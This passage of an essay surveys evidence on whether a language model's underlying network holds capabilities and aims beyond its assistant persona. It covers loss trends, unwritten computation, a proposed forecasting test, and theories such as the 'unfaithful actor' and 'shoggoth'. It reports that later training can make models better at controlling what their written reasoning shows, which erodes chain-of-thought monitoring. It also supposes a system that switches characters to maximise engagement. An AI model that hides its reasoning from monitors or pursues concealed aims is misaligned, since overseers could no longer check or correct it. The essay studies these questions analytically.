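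The direct evidence is mixed. Marks and colleagues cite Guo and colleagues (2025), who found that language models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are rare in the pre-training data, which suggests that later training adds little that is new. They also cite Donoway and colleagues (2025), whose small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. Comparisons of hidden states support the view that later training adds little. Features found in a base model usually carry over to its chat model, and in one study under 1% of features were specific to the chat model. But the features that carry over may also be the easiest to interpret, which would bias the count.

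Pachocki published the pre-training loss of OpenAI's base models on a fixed sample of the company's code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that this loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He infers that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. The assistant became much more capable even though the predictor, by this measure, stayed about the same.

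If it takes years of research and a great deal of reward training to get an ability out of a network, the training has probably supplied some of that ability, just as the experimenters supplied the missing names. Someone who believes that post-training only draws out ability can reply that GPT-4's base model had the ability all along, but that stretches the meaning of "had".

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much factors other than the loss contribute to capability. He compared open-weight reasoning models whose base models predict text equally well. Their scores on an index of capabilities still rose about half as fast as the best open models' scores did (52%, confidence interval 35% to 75%). He doesn't know whether this holds for the leading closed models. The result is compatible with either view of post-training, but it rules out inferring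 a network's usable ability from its predictive accuracy.

### Work that the model does not write down

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) provides the best recent evidence that capable processing happens before a model writes anything. A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, and developers read it to check what the model is doing. The study measured how well models solve problems without one. Models whose base versions predicted text better were also better at solving problems this way, and some changes to the architecture helped too.

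draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected further evidence of the same strong correlation. He also cites a news report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a design that runs the same layers several times and so allows more computation before each token.

These results bear directly on the third premise, because the unwritten computation produces right answers with no probe and no help from the experimenter. They also tie that ability to pre-training, as Pachocki's view predicts, although a correlation can't separate the effect of the loss from the effects of everything else that improves with it. But in the probing experiments the persona gives the wrong answer, whereas here it gives the right answer and only leaves out the steps, so its ability to solve the problem isn't hidden.

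OpenAI also found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by models can make a model better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. So later training may widen the gap between the network's computation and the persona's account of it, even as pre-training makes the computation stronger. The researchers call both measures imperfect proxies for how easily people can monitor a model, but they expect monitoring through written reasoning to become harder.

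### More capable than the character

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan and colleagues make the simplest case that the predictor is more capable than its characters. They call the combination of the base model, the program that samples from it, and the user interface a simulator. They argue that the simulator is far more powerful than any character, because the characters exist only when it runs and because its capacity is "at least the sum" of all of theirs.

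The argument shows that the network can do, one at a time, whatever its characters can do, but not that it can combine what they know. Similarly, a theatre company with one member who plays Hamlet and another who juggles can put on both acts, but it may have no one who can juggle while playing Hamlet.

There is a good reason to doubt that a base model combines knowledge well. Its training text comes mostly from people who each know a few things. Suppose that a fact known to nurses and a fact known to beekeepers together imply a treatment for some allergy, and that one document in a million is by somebody who knows both. Suppose too that working out the implication would lower the loss by 5 on each of ten tokens in that document. If documents average 1,000 tokens, the saving over the whole corpus is

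(10 × 5) / (1,000,000 × 1,000) = 0.00000005 per token

which is far too small to notice in the average loss. When a prompt asks such a model for an expert in both subjects, the likeliest continuation may be what a typical person who claims to be that expert would write.

The camera argument partly answers this. Text also records what happened, and events don't depend on what any one writer knows. If nurses' notes describe which beekeepers recovered, a network can lower its loss on those notes by combining the two facts, even if no nurse has done so. How often this happens is an empirical question, and presumably varies a lot between subjects.

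A character can also be more capable than the predictor is at any single step. Hubinger and colleagues note that reasoning in writing should let a model solve tasks that it can't solve in one pass through the network. Similarly, a novelist can spend a week on a deduction that her detective makes in a moment. Reward training also reinforces right answers whether or not any human writer would have found them, so the assistant may learn to combine facts that its base model wouldn't have combined. The persona would then be more capable than the predictor, at least on the tasks that developers reward.

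### More capable than any human

Yudkowsky, in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), gives the best-known argument that a predictor's ability need not stop at the human level. He asks the reader to imagine predicting the next word of all the text on the internet. That text probably includes a list of products of two primes, each followed by its factors. Whoever wrote an entry such as "8,633, 89, 97" chose 89 and 97 and multiplied them. The predictor sees 8,633 first and has to factor it, which is much harder. Similarly, the results section of a scientific paper is easy to write after the experiment, but the predictor has to forecast the results from the methods section.

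Yudkowsky concludes that predicting human text is harder than being a human, and that something trained on a different and harder task would be unlikely to think the way humans do. A network that predicts people needn't be much like a person, just as a person who predicts how a flint will chip isn't much like a flint.

The first half of the argument is sound, and it refutes the idea that a network trained on human text can't exceed the people who wrote it. But it concerns the task, not how well any network performs it. A network can keep lowering its loss for a long time by getting better at predicting ordinary prose, and never learn to factor large numbers. The comparison with being human is also less clear than it looks, because people also set themselves tasks with no upper limit on the ability required, such as curing every disease.

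In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues compared people with language models directly. One experiment measured how often people guessed the next token correctly, and the other examined the probabilities they gave. In both, people did worse than even fairly small models such as GPT-3 Ada.

So in a narrow sense, the fourth premise has been true for years. It was already true of models that were far worse than people at answering questions or writing programs, and for that reason it is weak evidence of anything broader. Much of the loss depends on things like punctuation, phrasing and the frequency of names, which people have little reason to track. (People also have no practice at spreading probability over thousands of tokens.)

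Predictors have since improved greatly, and very quickly in recent months. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to OpenAI's published figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Because the loss is an average of −log p, a fall of 0.156 multiplies the geometric mean probability of the right token by e^0.156, or 1.17. The earlier trend multiplied it by 1.02 a year. Mowshowitz mentions possible problems with the data, including a change in tokenization and the small sample, but doubts that they explain the shape of the curve.

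Nobody can reliably predict which abilities such a gain would bring. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky as saying that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

Most studies of the gap can't show that a model holds a fact nobody knows, because they score its answers against a key. If a probe finds that a model "knows" the maker of a bus or the winner of a prize, somebody already knew it and put it in a database. A model may well hold more such facts than any one person does.

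When a chat model does something no human has done, it does so in answers that everyone can read. This is evidence of ability beyond the human level, but not of extra ability hidden behind the persona.

### A test with unresolved questions

Forecasting makes it possible to test for hidden knowledge without an existing answer key. A researcher could collect questions about events that haven't happened yet and record three numbers for each: the probability the network gives to "Yes" as the next token, the percentage the assistant states, and the estimate of skilled human forecasters. Months later, the researcher could compare all three with what happened.

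Three precautions would matter:

- The researcher should first rescale each set of forecasts using older questions that the model can't have seen resolved. Otherwise the stated percentages might win or lose only because post-training has stretched the token probabilities.
- The prompt should make the date clear. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a language model has to infer when a text was written, and that it may not generalise well to times later than its training data. Given an undated question, a base model may predict an answer from the past.
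- The sample has to be large. If the difference in squared error between two methods varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.15, detecting an average difference of 0.01 at two standard errors takes (2 × 0.15 / 0.01)², or 900 questions.

If the rescaled token probabilities beat the assistant's stated forecasts, the network would hold information about the future that is missing from what its persona says. If they also beat the human forecasters, and the stated forecasts did not, that would be good evidence for all four premises, since no experimenter could have supplied the answers and a better forecast is useful as it stands. If the stated forecasts did better than the token probabilities, that would count against the argument, but only for this kind of question. It could mean that the assistant reaches a better estimate by reasoning than the network makes in a single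 step. It could also mean that the network's probability for "Yes" reflects what people would write rather than how likely the event is, as in Wagner and Abend's coin example.

### Capability and aims

None of the four premises implies that the capable thing behind the persona wants something, though people who accept all four often add this as a fifth. Shanahan and colleagues hold that the simulator is more powerful than its characters in one sense but much weaker in another, because it has no beliefs, preferences or goals, "not even simulated versions". Users who provoke a chat model into making threats bring out another character, and Shanahan and colleagues think it is a mistake to see that character as the network's true voice.

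Marks and colleagues set out a range of views about what, if anything, has aims besides the Assistant.

| View | What has aims | Would a full understanding of the Assistant predict the system's behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Only the characters, which the network runs as a neutral engine | Yes |
| Router | The characters and, in a limited way, a simple mechanism that chooses between them | Not always |
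| Faithful actor | Another character, which plays the Assistant without distorting it | Yes, as long as it stays in the part |
| Unfaithful actor | Another character, which bends the part to its own ends | No |
| Author or narrative | An implied author, or the direction of the story itself | No |
| Shoggoth (a monster from horror fiction, here wearing the Assistant as a mask) | The network itself, with a psychology that may be alien | No |

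The argument for the engine without aims is that adapting an existing character is simpler than building a new agent, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones into wings and flippers. Pre-training already teaches a network to simulate people who pursue goals, and most post-training trains it to behave like one helpful person in conversation.

The argument that a chat model has an agent behind its persona starts from reinforcement learning. Networks that began with random parameters and saw no human games have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level, so reward alone can produce goal-directed behaviour without a persona. As developers spend more on reward training, it could account for more of what a chat model does.

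The router falls between these two. Suppose a developer rewards a model for keeping users engaged. The network might learn to switch characters until one holds the user's attention. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement, although no character wants that.

The gap between probabilities and words doesn't seem to help us choose between these views, because all of them allow the network to hold information that the Assistant leaves out. A neutral engine holds what all its characters know, an author knows the plot, and a shoggoth may know anything. Evidence about the network's aims has to come from behaviour that serves some end across many characters and can't be explained by any of them.

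The coin that favoured the Assistant's preferred task is the closest example of such behaviour, and Marks and colleagues think three of the views could explain it. The network may have adopted the Assistant's preferences as its own. It may have learned to predict stories in which things go the way the Assistant likes. Or the Assistant's traits may have leaked into the other characters. They think the observations so far do little to distinguish between the views. They expect that as post-training grows, the case that it only draws out existing abilities may weaken, but they are less sure what will happen to the argument from economy. Marks and colleagues had not noticed the Assistant's character becoming a worse guide to behaviour during 2025, when developers scaled up post-training substantially.
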